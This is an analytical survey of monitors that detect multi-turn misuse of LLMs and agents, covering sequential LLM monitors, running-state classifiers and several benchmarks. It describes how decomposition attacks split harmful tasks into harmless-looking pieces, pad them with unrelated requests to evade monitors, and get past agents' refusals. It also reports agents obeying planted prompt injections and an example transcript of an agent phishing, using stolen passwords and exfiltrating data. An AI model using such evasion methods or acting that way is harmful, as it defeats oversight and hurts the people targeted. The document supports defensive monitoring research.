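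Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) designed what they call a sequential monitor for decomposition attacks. After each new request, it sends the whole series so far to an LLM, which estimates how likely the series is to serve a harmful goal. The series includes tool call results but not the assistant's replies.

One version of the prompt comes close to asking about intent directly, by having the LLM list up to five possible goals for the user and a probability of harm for each. The monitor takes the highest probability. For the supplier session, the list might include covering for a colleague and diverting a payment. Using only the highest number could be unfair to the clerk, because fraud is a possible, though unlikely, explanation of her questions.

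Chen and colleagues also built a dataset called DecomposedHarm. They took harmful tasks from an existing test for AI agents and split each into a series of smaller requests, which people then checked. The part of the dataset that covers agents has 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series has 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reused this dataset in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a wider comparison of monitors. They had Google's Gemma 4 model write the missing replies and tool results, then ran their own version of the sequential monitor, which also reads the assistant's replies. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10 percent of harmless sessions.

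As a monitor, Gemma 4 caught 97.5 percent of harmful sessions when it reread the whole conversation and 80.7 percent when it judged each reply alone. Part of that difference came from the question, because the first setup asked about the purpose of the requests and the second asked about the assistant's latest action. When Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor the full conversation but asked only about the latest action, it caught 95.3 percent, so most of the gain came from the history.

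The advantage held for all nine LLMs that ran both monitors, and AUC rose by 0.033 to 0.089. With the history, even a model with 2 billion parameters caught 88 percent of harmful sessions, compared with 69 percent without it. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that sequential monitors remain strong on cheap models.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Pramod and colleagues also tested nine prompts written by Chen and colleagues. Gemma 4 caught 94 percent of harmful sessions with the simplest prompt. But with four prompts that included worked examples, it gave the maximum score to 10 to 31 percent of harmless sessions, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the limit.

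A false-positive limit of 10 percent is also high. If 1 percent of sessions are harmful, about nine in ten flagged sessions could be harmless, so a flag would be a reasonable basis for a closer look but a poor reason to block someone.

A user could try to hide a series of requests by mixing in unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues reported that this makes harmful series harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues tested a mild version by adding a harmless request to each gap between requests with a probability of one half. A series of seven requests has six gaps, so it would gain three requests on average. Recall fell for every monitor they tried on Gemma 4, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points.

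That is reassuring when a user adds only a little padding. An LLM that rereads everything can discount a few questions about other subjects, whereas those questions would dilute the evidence in a tool that averages its scores. But a patient user could add 30 unrelated requests instead of three, and this test doesn't measure how well a monitor would perform then.

### The cost of rereading

Rereading the transcript costs little in a conversation as short as the supplier session, but the cost grows quickly with length. Suppose a session has 20 turns of 500 tokens each. Reading each turn once takes

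20 × 500 = 10,000 tokens

Rereading the full transcript after every turn takes

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 tokens

The second figure is 10.5 times the first. For *n* turns of equal length, rereading multiplies the number of tokens by (*n* + 1)/2. At 40 turns, the monitor would read 410,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

Pramod and colleagues also count the monitor's output. Each monitor explains its score in a few sentences, and for most models the researchers average the scores from five attempts. At 100 tokens per attempt, five attempts on each of 20 turns would add 10,000 output tokens, and providers usually charge more for output than for input.

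The simplest way to save money is to check less often. Rereading the transcript after every fifth turn would take only 25,000 tokens, but a harmful session could then continue for up to four turns before the next check. Caching and two-stage screening can reduce the cost without that delay.

Caching stores the calculations that an LLM has already made for a piece of text. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the LLM can reuse those calculations and do most of its work on the new part. In the 20-turn session, only 10,000 tokens would need full processing, and the other 95,000 would come from the cache. If a cached token cost a tenth as much as a new one, the session would cost as much as 19,500 new tokens. If a user returns after a long break, the cache may no longer be available, and the monitor would have to process the whole transcript again.

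A probe saves more processing because the model being monitored has already read the conversation. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures this kind of monitor as if it had to reread the conversation separately, which takes more processing as the conversation grows. A monitor built into the model's normal operation would only have to calculate the score.

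Two-stage screening limits how often a larger classifier, which needs more compute, reads the transcript. Cunningham and colleagues' probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of traffic. If a probe forwarded the same share of turns in this example, spread evenly over the session, the larger classifier would read about 5,800 tokens on average.

| Method | Tokens per 20-turn session |
|---|---|
| Read each turn once | 10,000 |
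| Reread the transcript every turn | 105,000 |
| Reread every turn, with cached tokens at a tenth of the price | equivalent to 19,500 |
| Probe every turn, reread the transcript on 5.5% of turns | about 5,800, plus the probe |

With a good first stage, checking the whole transcript can therefore take less compute than running an ordinary filter on every message. Caching and screening together save less than multiplying their separate savings would suggest, because a larger classifier that first reads a session at turn 15 has no stored calculations for the first 14 turns.

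The share of flagged turns would also vary between companies. Anthropic's probe looks for a few rare and distinctive subjects. A probe for payment fraud in a finance department would probably flag far more ordinary work, and the second stage would cost proportionally more to run.

The first stage must also consider the earlier messages. If a company used a small single-message filter to decide which sessions to send to the larger classifier, all six messages of the supplier session would probably pass the filter, and the larger classifier would never read them.

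## Classifiers that keep a running score

A running-state classifier keeps a summary or score for each session, so it can use earlier messages without rereading them. When a new turn arrives, it combines the stored state with the new text, calculates a verdict, and saves the updated state. Because it reads each turn only once, the 20-turn session in the earlier example would take 10,000 tokens instead of 105,000.

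This approach also suits interfaces that store the conversation on the provider's server, where a gateway filter may receive, for example, only message 6 and a reference number. A running-state classifier can work with just these if it has already processed the first five messages and can match the new request to the right session.

The disadvantage is that the classifier can't reread earlier messages. An LLM that rereads the supplier session can reconsider the calendar question in message 3 after the user asks about bank details in message 4. A running-state classifier has to extract whatever matters from message 3 before message 4 arrives, and it can't recover anything it leaves out.

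### How DeepContext updates its state

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a running-state classifier from the security vendor Highflame, where they work. It handles each turn in three steps:

1. An encoder converts the user's new message into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. It gives extra weight to words that help to detect attacks such as prompt injection and jailbreaks.
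2. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, combines this embedding with the state stored after the previous turn.
3. A final classifier receives the updated state and the new embedding side by side, and calculates a probability of harm.

The second step uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard type of recurrent network. It updates each number in the state as follows:

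*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ × *c*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old value, *c*ₜ is a proposed new value, and *z*ₜ is a gate between 0 and 1. The network calculates the proposed value and the gate from the new embedding and the old state. The updated value is a weighted average of the old and proposed values, and the gate is the weight on the proposed value. If the old value is 0.2, the proposed value is 0.8 and the gate is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. With a gate of 0.9, the result is 0.74, because a larger gate overwrites more of the old state.

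A simple moving average works the same way, but uses the same proportion at every step. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses one to monitor a single reply as the model generates it, and raises an alert only when the score stays above the threshold for three steps in a row. A GRU can instead learn to keep its gate nearly closed on irrelevant turns, so that the score fades less over a long conversation. If the gate stayed at 0.25 for five unrelated turns that each proposed a value of 0, the 0.35 in the example would shrink to 0.08.

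The third step includes the new embedding because the mixing could dilute the evidence from one blatantly harmful message. With both the embedding and the state, the classifier can flag such a message on the first turn.

The stored state stays the same size however long the conversation gets. DeepContext's state has 2,048 numbers for each of three recurrent layers, which would take about 12 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Albrethsen and colleagues report a delay of 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor. They suggest that companies could monitor these states instead of storing and reviewing large text logs. Companies would then hold less sensitive text, but alerts would be hard to check, because an analyst investigating the supplier session would have 6,144 numbers and no record of what the user asked.

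Training determines what the state retains. Highflame used 437,058 conversations, about 20 percent of them malicious, and a training method that gives more weight to difficult examples. The network's error on an example counts for a hundredth of the usual amount if it gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent, and for a quarter if it gives a probability of 50 percent.

DeepContext could in principle learn that two harmless requests are suspicious together, which a running total of points can't do. But it would probably perform poorly on the supplier session. Its encoder emphasises attack vocabulary, and a question about someone's calendar contains none. It also reads only the user's messages, so the date the assistant found never enters the state.

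### Three signals and a weighted sum

Mishra and colleagues designed a running score that people can interpret more easily. It combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1.

The first is drift from the declared purpose, described earlier. The calculation compares the embeddings of that purpose and of a summary of the conversation so far. This gives 0 if the embeddings point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, and halving that number gives a score from 0 to 1.

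The second signal measures how much sensitive information the model has disclosed. A program extracts people, organisations and other entities from the replies and records which facts about each have come out. For a person, the facts are name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. If a session concerns one person, the score is

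(share of the total weight disclosed) × (share of the facts disclosed)²

Squaring the second share makes the score rise faster as the profile nears completion. Disclosing half the facts, with half the total weight, would give a score of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, while a complete profile would score 1.

This signal is somewhat relevant to the supplier session because it counts a person's schedule as sensitive. But the thief doesn't need a complete profile. If he learned only the approver's name, role and absence dates, the score might stay near 0.125, below the 0.20 at which Mishra and colleagues suggest a warning based on this signal alone.

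The third signal tracks whether the model is refusing less often. The program uses a keyword list to find replies that contain a refusal or a hedge, then fits a straight line to the results over the last six turns. If the line slopes downward, the score rises. The model never refuses in the supplier session, so the line stays flat.

With the default weights, the combined score is

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × refusal decline

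If the three signals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, the calculation is

0.14 + 0.135 + 0.14 = 0.415

which is just below the default warning level of 0.45. If the next reply raises the disclosure signal to 0.4, the total becomes 0.46 and triggers a warning. An analyst can then see that disclosures contributed 0.18 of the total. Mishra and colleagues recommend responding in stages, starting with a warning and a question about the user's purpose, and ending the session only if the risk persists.

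The default settings don't fit the formula perfectly. The formula scales a flat refusal trend to 0.5, so a conversation with no refusals scores at least 0.10 before the other signals contribute, but Mishra and colleagues chose the defaults using simulated sessions, and the harmless ones stayed below 0.09.

Their published code also loses much of the speed advantage of a running score, because it recalculates the signals over the whole conversation at every turn. The delay per turn was 73 milliseconds in an 8-turn session and 1,743 milliseconds in a 128-turn session.

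### Why the simple sum did poorly

Mishra and colleagues tested the weighted sum on 240 synthetic sessions, half of them harmful. Every session had eight user turns, and each harmful session had harmless counterparts on similar topics. The sum's AUC was 0.598, barely better than chance. At a threshold set to catch 90 percent of harmful sessions, the sum also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

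The average conceals large differences between the three types of misuse in the test:

| Type of misuse | Weighted sum | Drift alone | Sum without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.909 |
| Behavioural conditioning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation leakage | 0.159 | 0.000 | 0.678 |

An AUC below 0.5 means a detector tends to rank harmless sessions as more dangerous than harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues attribute the failure on aggregation leakage to the disclosure signal. The harmless sessions asked about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the harmful ones used invented names. The extraction program recognised more entities in the harmless sessions and so counted more disclosures in them.

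Their results suggest that drift caused more of the misranking. By itself, drift ranked every harmless session in this group above every harmful one. Without drift, the remaining two signals ranked them slightly better than chance. Drift measures any movement away from the opening subject, so the clerk's score could rise if she asked about lunch, and a harmless conversation that covers many topics can score higher than one in which a user patiently collects facts about a single target.

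Better weights helped only partly. On a larger set with five types of misuse, the best combination Mishra and colleagues found had an AUC of 0.784, but it gave 95 percent of the weight to a decline in refusals and none to drift. A company using those weights would have almost no protection against a user whom the model never refuses.

### What a learned combination added

Mishra and colleagues then replaced the fixed weights with the small neural network mentioned earlier, a GRU that can respond to combinations of signals. At each turn, it receives the three signals and five other numbers, including the length of the reply, the turn number and the score from an ordinary single-message filter.

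The learned version had an AUC of 0.993 on the synthetic test. Much of that success came from recognising the wording of the templates used to generate the sessions. When Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates and retrained the network on the new sessions, the AUC fell to 0.829 overall and to 0.417, below chance, on fragmentation. A variant trained to ignore the differences between types of misuse kept the same overall AUC after the rewording.

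The result on attacks written by people is more encouraging. Trained only on synthetic sessions, the learned version had an AUC of 0.919 on the 972 three-turn sessions described earlier, compared with 0.997 for Qwen3Guard. That is surprisingly good for a network that works from eight numbers per turn, although the earlier caveat about mixed collections applies here too.

The learned version ranked chats well but wasn't a useful alarm. At the threshold chosen on the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7 percent of the human-written attacks, or about 155 of 750, and flagged 1.8 percent of the harmless chats. A company could lower the threshold, but catching 90 percent of the attacks would have meant flagging 16 percent of the harmless chats. The company would also need examples of real misuse to choose the new threshold, and few companies have many.

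The learned version was much weaker on types of misuse that were absent from its training. Mishra and colleagues trained it on four types and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each type:

| Type left out of training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Behavioural conditioning | 1.000 |
| Harmful requests within an established role | 0.745 |
| Harmful requests among long harmless distractions | 0.636 |
| Aggregation leakage | 0.418 |
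| Fragmentation | 0.339 |

The average was 0.628. Training on four types instead of two raised the average considerably, so a wider range of examples might help further. But the two patterns the classifier ranked worse than chance were the ones closest to the supplier session. Mishra and colleagues therefore don't present it as a general detector for new kinds of misuse.

The inputs may also need work. When Mishra and colleagues compared the refusal signal with labels from Llama Guard 3 on 200 passages, the two agreed on only 11.5 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the refusal signal measures whether refusals are declining, while Llama Guard 3 judges whether the content is unsafe. But the agreement was also no better than chance, and chance agreement can be that low only if one method labelled nearly everything unsafe and the other labelled nearly everything safe. A flat trend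 receives a score of 0.5, which was also the cut-off for the refusal signal, so this signal may have labelled nearly every passage unsafe.

### The length shortcut

A running score tends to grow with each turn, which makes it especially prone to misleading test results. If the harmful conversations in a test are longer than the harmless ones, a detector can appear excellent just by counting turns.

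The weighted sum had an AUC of 0.9999 on CoSafe, a collection in which turn count alone separates gradual attacks from direct ones. A direct attack has only one user turn, so it cannot drift and its score stays near zero. Mishra and colleagues also compared the same gradual attacks with 132 ordinary chats that had three user turns as well. The same formula could no longer benefit from a difference in length, and its AUC fell to 0.083. In a separate check, the threshold chosen on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary chats.

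GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.659 on the CoSafe transcripts, lower than counting turns. The direct attacks were harmful too, so even a model that judged harm correctly would probably not have ranked them below the gradual ones.

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) found a similar problem in data where the difference in length was reversed. In 7,525 conversations, one LLM attacked three others and a copy of itself by gradual escalation. The researchers tried to predict which attacks would succeed with a classifier that used the path each conversation traced through embedding space, including how far it travelled, how directly, and when it changed sharply.

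The classifier had an AUC of 0.991, almost entirely because of conversation length. The attack software stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks continued to the eight-turn limit. Removing the turn count from the classifier's inputs made almost no difference. The total distance travelled also grows with every turn, so the classifier could use that instead.

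To correct for this, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was about 0.61, compared with 0.49 for Llama Guard 4.

They also estimated how much of the original result came from length. Let *d* be the separation between successful and failed attacks, measured in standard deviations. If length and the shape of the path provide independent evidence, and the scores follow bell curves, then

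*d*²(total) = *d*²(length) + *d*²(shape)

An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a *d* of 3.35, and an AUC of 0.70 to a *d* of 0.74. Shape accounts for 0.74² / 3.35², or 4.9 percent of the total, and length for the other 95.1 percent. The assumptions are too simple for the exact figure to mean much, but the drop in AUC supports the conclusion that length accounts for most of the total.

The remaining signal is real but weak. In the corrected six-turn test, the classifiers caught about two-thirds of the successful attacks, and about 30 percent of their flags were correct, compared with 22 percent for flagging at random. The test also leaves out most successful attacks, since only about 12 percent of them lasted six turns.

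Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results can't be used to estimate false alarms on ordinary users. They do show why a detector that relies on conversation length is unlikely to work across datasets. If it learned from CoSafe that longer conversations are more dangerous, it would rank these attacks in the wrong order, because here the short ones succeeded.

Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equalizing conversation lengths, and treating the gap as a measure of how much length affects the results. Albrethsen and colleagues didn't report such a check for DeepContext. In their comparison with commercial tools, the attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, so length may account for some of DeepContext's lead. Including a program that only counted turns in the comparison would have been easy and informative.

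Developers can also try to remove the shortcut during training. Mishra and colleagues added a second network that predicts the number of turns from the GRU's state, and penalised the GRU whenever the prediction was right. This raised the AUC from 0.881 to 0.993 on the original synthetic sessions, but lowered it from 0.931 to 0.829 on the reworded ones. Matching session lengths in the test data is therefore a more dependable safeguard than a training penalty, at least for finding out whether a detector works.

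### Carrying a verdict on the reply forward

DeepContext updates its state from the user's messages, but the model's replies can also show where a conversation is heading. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, have an LLM check some replies after the user has received them. If a reply might help with a harmful goal, that verdict raises the risk score of the next turn:

risk = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

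Here *R* is a score from 1 to 5 for the new request, and *H* combines the previous verdicts on the conversation and on the reply. The multiplier falls from 1 to 0 as *R* rises, so the history counts most when the new request looks harmless. Suppose *H* is 2 and *R* is 3. The total is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, which is above the refusal threshold of 3.5. Without the history, the system would have answered the same request under extra safety instructions.

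In one test, 1.6 percent of automated attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 17.1 percent when it didn't check replies. The verdict comes too late to stop the reply that triggered it, but Ma and colleagues argue that a gradual attack usually needs more turns to reach its goal.

THRD is only partly a running-state classifier because, although it carries verdicts forward, a separate component still rereads the whole conversation at each turn. The full system takes 15 to 22 seconds per turn, which would be hard to accept in an office chat assistant.

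It also has an unusually strict form of memory, in which one refusal makes the system refuse every later turn in the session. Removing this rule raised the attackers' success rate from 1.6 to 5.2 percent, but Ma and colleagues measured false refusals only on single prompts, where the rule has no effect. If the system wrongly refused 1 percent of harmless messages, and these errors were independent, it would lock about 18 percent of harmless 20-turn sessions.

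## How the tools compare on multi-turn misuse

Albrethsen and colleagues tested their running-state classifier DeepContext and nine other tools on the same 1,010 conversations. Their comparison is unusually direct because it includes commercial cloud filters alongside guard models and small encoders.

### Ten tools on the same conversations

The 210 attacks included 35 from each of six public collections, some written by people and some generated by software. The 800 harmless conversations covered general chat, tool use, instruction following and ordinary requests for help. The false-positive rates below follow from the published recall and precision.

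| Tool | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 4% |
| DeBERTa injection classifier | 61% | 62% | 10% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 60% | 76% | 5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 nano, prompted as a judge | 55% | 81% | 3% |
| Google Model Armor | 54% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 6% |
| AWS prompt attack filter | 40% | 36% | 19% |
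| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 36% | 84% | 2% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 11% | 62% | 2% |

DeepContext caught far more attacks than Granite Guardian and GPT-5 nano at nearly the same false-alarm rate, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain its lead. AWS's filter raised the most false alarms, flagging 84 attacks and about 149 harmless conversations.

Highflame, which sells DeepContext, ran the test, and its choice of data probably helped its product. DeepContext's training data included conversations from three of the test's sources. Albrethsen and colleagues kept the test conversations themselves out of training, but a classifier can still learn the style of a collection. Two of the shared sources supplied 70 of the 210 attacks. Even if DeepContext caught all 70, it must have caught about 104 of the other 140, or 74 percent. That would still be a good result, but the paper doesn't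 break down the other tools' results by source, so we can't tell how much of DeepContext's lead would remain without those 70 attacks. Highflame keeps the full training set private, so the overlap may be larger than the paper lists. The difference in length mentioned earlier may also have helped DeepContext.

The cloud results are harder to interpret. In a separate test on single prompts, AWS's filter caught 4 percent of harmful requests and Azure's caught none, while Google's caught 96 percent. The AWS and Azure products probably missed so many because they are designed to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, not harmful requests in general. Azure's 11 percent therefore shows that Prompt Shields alone is poor protection against these attacks, but it is weak evidence of how well Azure's full set of filters would do. AWS's result may also depend on how the developer tags the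 user's text, which the paper doesn't describe.

One of the speed comparisons is also unreliable. The results table lists an average delay of 125 milliseconds per turn for Granite Guardian, which few users would notice. The discussion section lists 1,430 milliseconds and describes the model as unusable for live chat.

### When more history doesn't help

Albrethsen and colleagues gave four of the language models either the full conversation or only its last five turns. The numbers are F1 scores.

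| Model | Full conversation | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Three models scored higher when given less text, and Qwen3Guard scored the same either way. Albrethsen and colleagues argue that harmless early turns dilute the signs of an attack. The comparison of ten tools uses each model's higher score, so it doesn't put these models at a disadvantage.

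The instructions may matter as much as the length. The prompt for GPT-5 nano lists warning signs such as commands to ignore earlier instructions and "direct requests for illegal acts", but it doesn't include a check for whether the turns together serve a harmful goal. Llama Guard 4's template calls for a verdict on the last message only. A model instructed to find one bad message has to ignore most of the text that a longer transcript adds. The result is therefore good evidence against pasting a long history into an existing filter, but weaker evidence against using the history at all.

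Another test appears to show that some tools do better without the conversation history. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, which averages the scores of up to nine small classifiers, each a copy of Prompt Guard 2 further trained on a different collection of attacks. The researchers tested it on 2,400 conversations, a little under half of them harmful. In one setup, each tool scored the whole conversation as a single text. In the other, it scored each turn alone and flagged the conversation if any turn's score crossed the threshold.

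| Tool and input | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (nine classifiers), whole conversation | 84.5% | 50.8% | 33.7 | 0.704 |
| BAGEL (nine classifiers), turn by turn | 82.0% | 59.7% | 22.3 | 0.664 |
| OpenAI moderation, whole conversation | 11.4% | 6.2% | 5.2 | 0.192 |
| OpenAI moderation, turn by turn | 29.1% | 23.9% | 5.2 | 0.375 |
| ShieldGemma, whole conversation | 16.5% | 10.0% | 6.5 | 0.258 |
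| ShieldGemma, turn by turn | 22.5% | 19.6% | 2.9 | 0.312 |
| ToxicDetector, whole conversation | 51.4% | 6.7% | 44.7 | 0.647 |

OpenAI's moderation service and ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, had higher F1 scores when they checked each turn separately. But checking turns separately gives a tool several chances to flag a conversation, whether it is harmful or harmless.

The "difference" column is recall minus the false-positive rate, so a tool that flagged conversations at random would score zero. By this measure, OpenAI's service did no better when it scored turns separately, and ShieldGemma did worse. BAGEL did better with the whole conversation by either measure, even though its classifiers accept only 512 tokens and Hassan and colleagues had to truncate longer conversations.

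F1 is also a poor guide to which tool is best here. A program that flagged every conversation would have had an F1 of about 0.65, the same as ToxicDetector, which caught half the attacks with few false alarms. BAGEL had the highest F1, but it flagged half the harmless conversations. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that ToxicDetector did better when they gave equal weight to harmful and harmless conversations. They also point out that they trained BAGEL only on single messages, so its result shows what that training alone can achieve.

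### Tasks split into acceptable pieces

If one turn in an attack is obviously harmful, a filter can catch it without considering the others. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark designed to avoid such turns. It contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that work with databases, code repositories and messaging systems. About 22 percent of the tasks involve financial crime. An LLM split each task into an average of six subtasks, each meant to look harmless alone.

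To check the splits, they gave each subtask to three guard models without the rest of the task. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3 percent of the subtasks benign, Granite Guardian 4.1 labelled 97.0 percent, and Qwen3Guard labelled 96.5 percent. With six subtasks per task, each model raised about 0.16 to 0.21 flags per task, so each must have passed at least 79 of every 100 tasks without a flag.

People who checked 150 of the subtasks agreed with the guard models' labels 95 to 99 percent of the time, so the models were not at fault. The subtasks were acceptable when read alone, so a better single-message classifier would not have found anything more. Because the researchers designed the tasks to have this property, the check can't show how common such attacks are.

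Splitting the tasks was also effective against the agents' own safety training. Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six refused between 88.3 and 96.4 percent of the tasks when they received the whole task. When they received the subtasks in separate conversations, they refused at least one subtask in 5.5 to 16.6 percent of tasks. The share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 2.8 percent to between 42.7 and 68.3 percent. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in using the software rather than refusals.

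The agents had no record of the earlier subtasks except the files and other changes left behind. The result therefore shows what happens when a model or filter lacks that history, but not what the model or filter would do if it had it.

### What the full history adds

The Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests that directly, using about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent at work. Some are decomposition attacks. Others are prompt injections, in which the user is honest but an outsider has planted an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email.

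| Part of the benchmark | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Decomposition attacks | 582 |
| Harmless tasks of the same kind | 583 |
| Decomposition attacks padded with harmless requests | 582 |
| Copies of attacks that end in a refusal | 1,644 |
| Injections that the agent obeys | 1,881 |
| Injections that the agent ignores | 947 |

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen use a general-purpose LLM with different prompts, and three use guard models. Four of the prompted monitors are enough to explain the main results:

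- The **single-message monitor** reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it.
- The **intent monitor** is the sequential monitor described earlier, which judges the purpose of the whole history.
- The **action monitor** reads the full history but rates only the agent's latest action.
- The **quote monitor** has one LLM call pick out suspicious passages from the history, and a second call rate the agent from those passages and the user's first message.

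The results below use Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, again with false alarms limited to 10 percent. The decomposition figures include padded attacks, so they are slightly lower than the earlier figures for unpadded attacks.

| Monitor | Decomposition AUC | Decomposition recall | Injection AUC | Injection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | none within the limit |
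| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quote | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

Reading the history helps in detecting decomposition attacks, whereas Albrethsen and colleagues found that their judges did worse when given more text. One likely reason for the difference is that the intent monitor is prompted to judge the tasks as a group, which makes the earlier messages directly relevant.

The single-message monitor's recall is also surprisingly high for attacks that are supposed to look harmless piece by piece. This monitor reads the agent's messages, which often describe a plainly harmful action, such as logging in with stolen passwords, even if the users' requests look harmless.

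The benchmark is only a limited guide to the supplier session. In 105 of its 1,164 decomposition attacks, an LLM that labelled the transcripts found no action by the agent that was harmful in itself. These cases are the closest to the supplier session, in which the assistant only answers questions and drafts a message. Pramod and colleagues included them in the AUC but left them out of the recall figures.

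The benchmark is also artificial. Gemma was shown the user's hidden goal when it wrote the agent's side of the decomposition attacks, which could have made the agent's messages more revealing than real ones. To check, Pramod and colleagues rebuilt 50 attacks without showing the model the goal. The intent monitor's AUC on the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881.

A much stricter limit on false alarms, such as 2 percent, would rule out most of these monitors. With Gemma 4, the single-message, intent and action monitors had six results between them, one for each kind of attack. Five of the six would have had no usable threshold at that limit, because more than 2 percent of harmless transcripts received the highest score.

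### Whose intent a monitor is judging

The intent monitor was the best of the four tools on decomposition attacks but barely better than chance on injections. At any usable threshold, it would have flagged at least 63 percent of the harmless injection transcripts.

Suppose the clerk in the supplier session asks the assistant to summarise an email that contains a planted instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The assistant ignores the instruction and writes the summary. A monitor that checks for malicious intent anywhere in the conversation will find it in the email, even though neither the clerk nor the assistant did anything wrong. Every injection transcript in the benchmark contains a planted instruction, and the harmful and harmless ones differ only in how the agent responds to it.

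The action monitor is given the same history but a different question, and its AUC was 0.985. It also scores only the agent's messages, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gain. The pattern held for other models. The intent monitor's AUC on injections ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across nine LLMs, while the action monitor's ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 across ten.

Pramod and colleagues conclude that monitors should judge what the agent does, wherever the danger comes from. The change lowered AUC by only 0.008 on decomposition attacks, so this is good advice for agents that can send emails or move money. The advice is less convincing for an assistant that only gives information, since the harmful action, like the thief's fraud, may happen outside the session.

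### One guard model in three tests

The benchmark results for guard models also show how little a single recall figure says about a tool. Llama Guard 4 appears in all three of the following tests:

| Test | What Llama Guard 4 read | Harmful items flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompBench | One subtask alone | about 3% | not measured |
| DeepContext comparison | The last five turns | 42% | 6% |
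| Oxford, injections | The transcript so far | 49% | at most 10% |
| Oxford, unpadded decomposition attacks | The transcript so far | 83% | at most 10% |

The amount of history is only one difference. Pramod and colleagues used Llama Guard 4's probability for "unsafe" and chose the threshold that caught the most attacks within their limit. The Oxford transcripts also include the agent's actions, which give a content classifier more to recognise than a series of questions would.

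Llama Guard 4 caught 83 percent of the decomposition attacks, slightly more than the 81 percent caught by the single-message Gemma monitor. Replacing its standard categories with a list written for the benchmark raised recall to 89 percent. It caught a far smaller share of the injections, and the new list helped little there. Qwen3Guard showed the same pattern, catching 69 percent of the decomposition attacks and 24 percent of the injections. Neither model has a category for an agent that follows someone else's instructions.

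### When a flag arrives

A flag on the first message and a flag raised after the damage is done count equally toward recall. Albrethsen and colleagues also measured how early each tool raised its first flag. DeepContext took an average of 4.24 turns and Azure's filter took 8. But a tool that immediately flagged every conversation, including harmless ones, would have the best possible average.

A sample transcript in the paper shows why an early flag can be hard to judge. DeepContext blocked a user at the question "Who do you think I am?", with a score of 0.541. In the next turn, the user falsely claimed to be an administrator. That claim makes the block look well timed, but an honest user could have asked the same question.

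Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, a stretch of the transcript in which a first flag counts as well timed. It depends on three messages from the agent:

- *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- *O* is the first message in which it commits to the user's or attacker's final goal.
- *O*ₑₓₑ꜀ is the first tool call at or after *O*, which carries out that goal.

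If *t*\* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the monitor gets credit when

*E* ≤ *t*\* ≤ *O*ₑₓₑ꜀

A flag before *E* is early, and one after *O*ₑₓₑ꜀ is late. The window between these two points has a median length of ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for injections.

In one example, the agent helps a user steal financial data from a company. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0:

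| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email meant to trick staff into giving up their passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it (*E*) | Well timed |
| 51 | Logs in with a stolen password | Well timed |
| 67 | Commits to sending the stolen data to the attacker (*O*) | Well timed |
| 68 | Sends the data (*O*ₑₓₑ꜀) | Well timed |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

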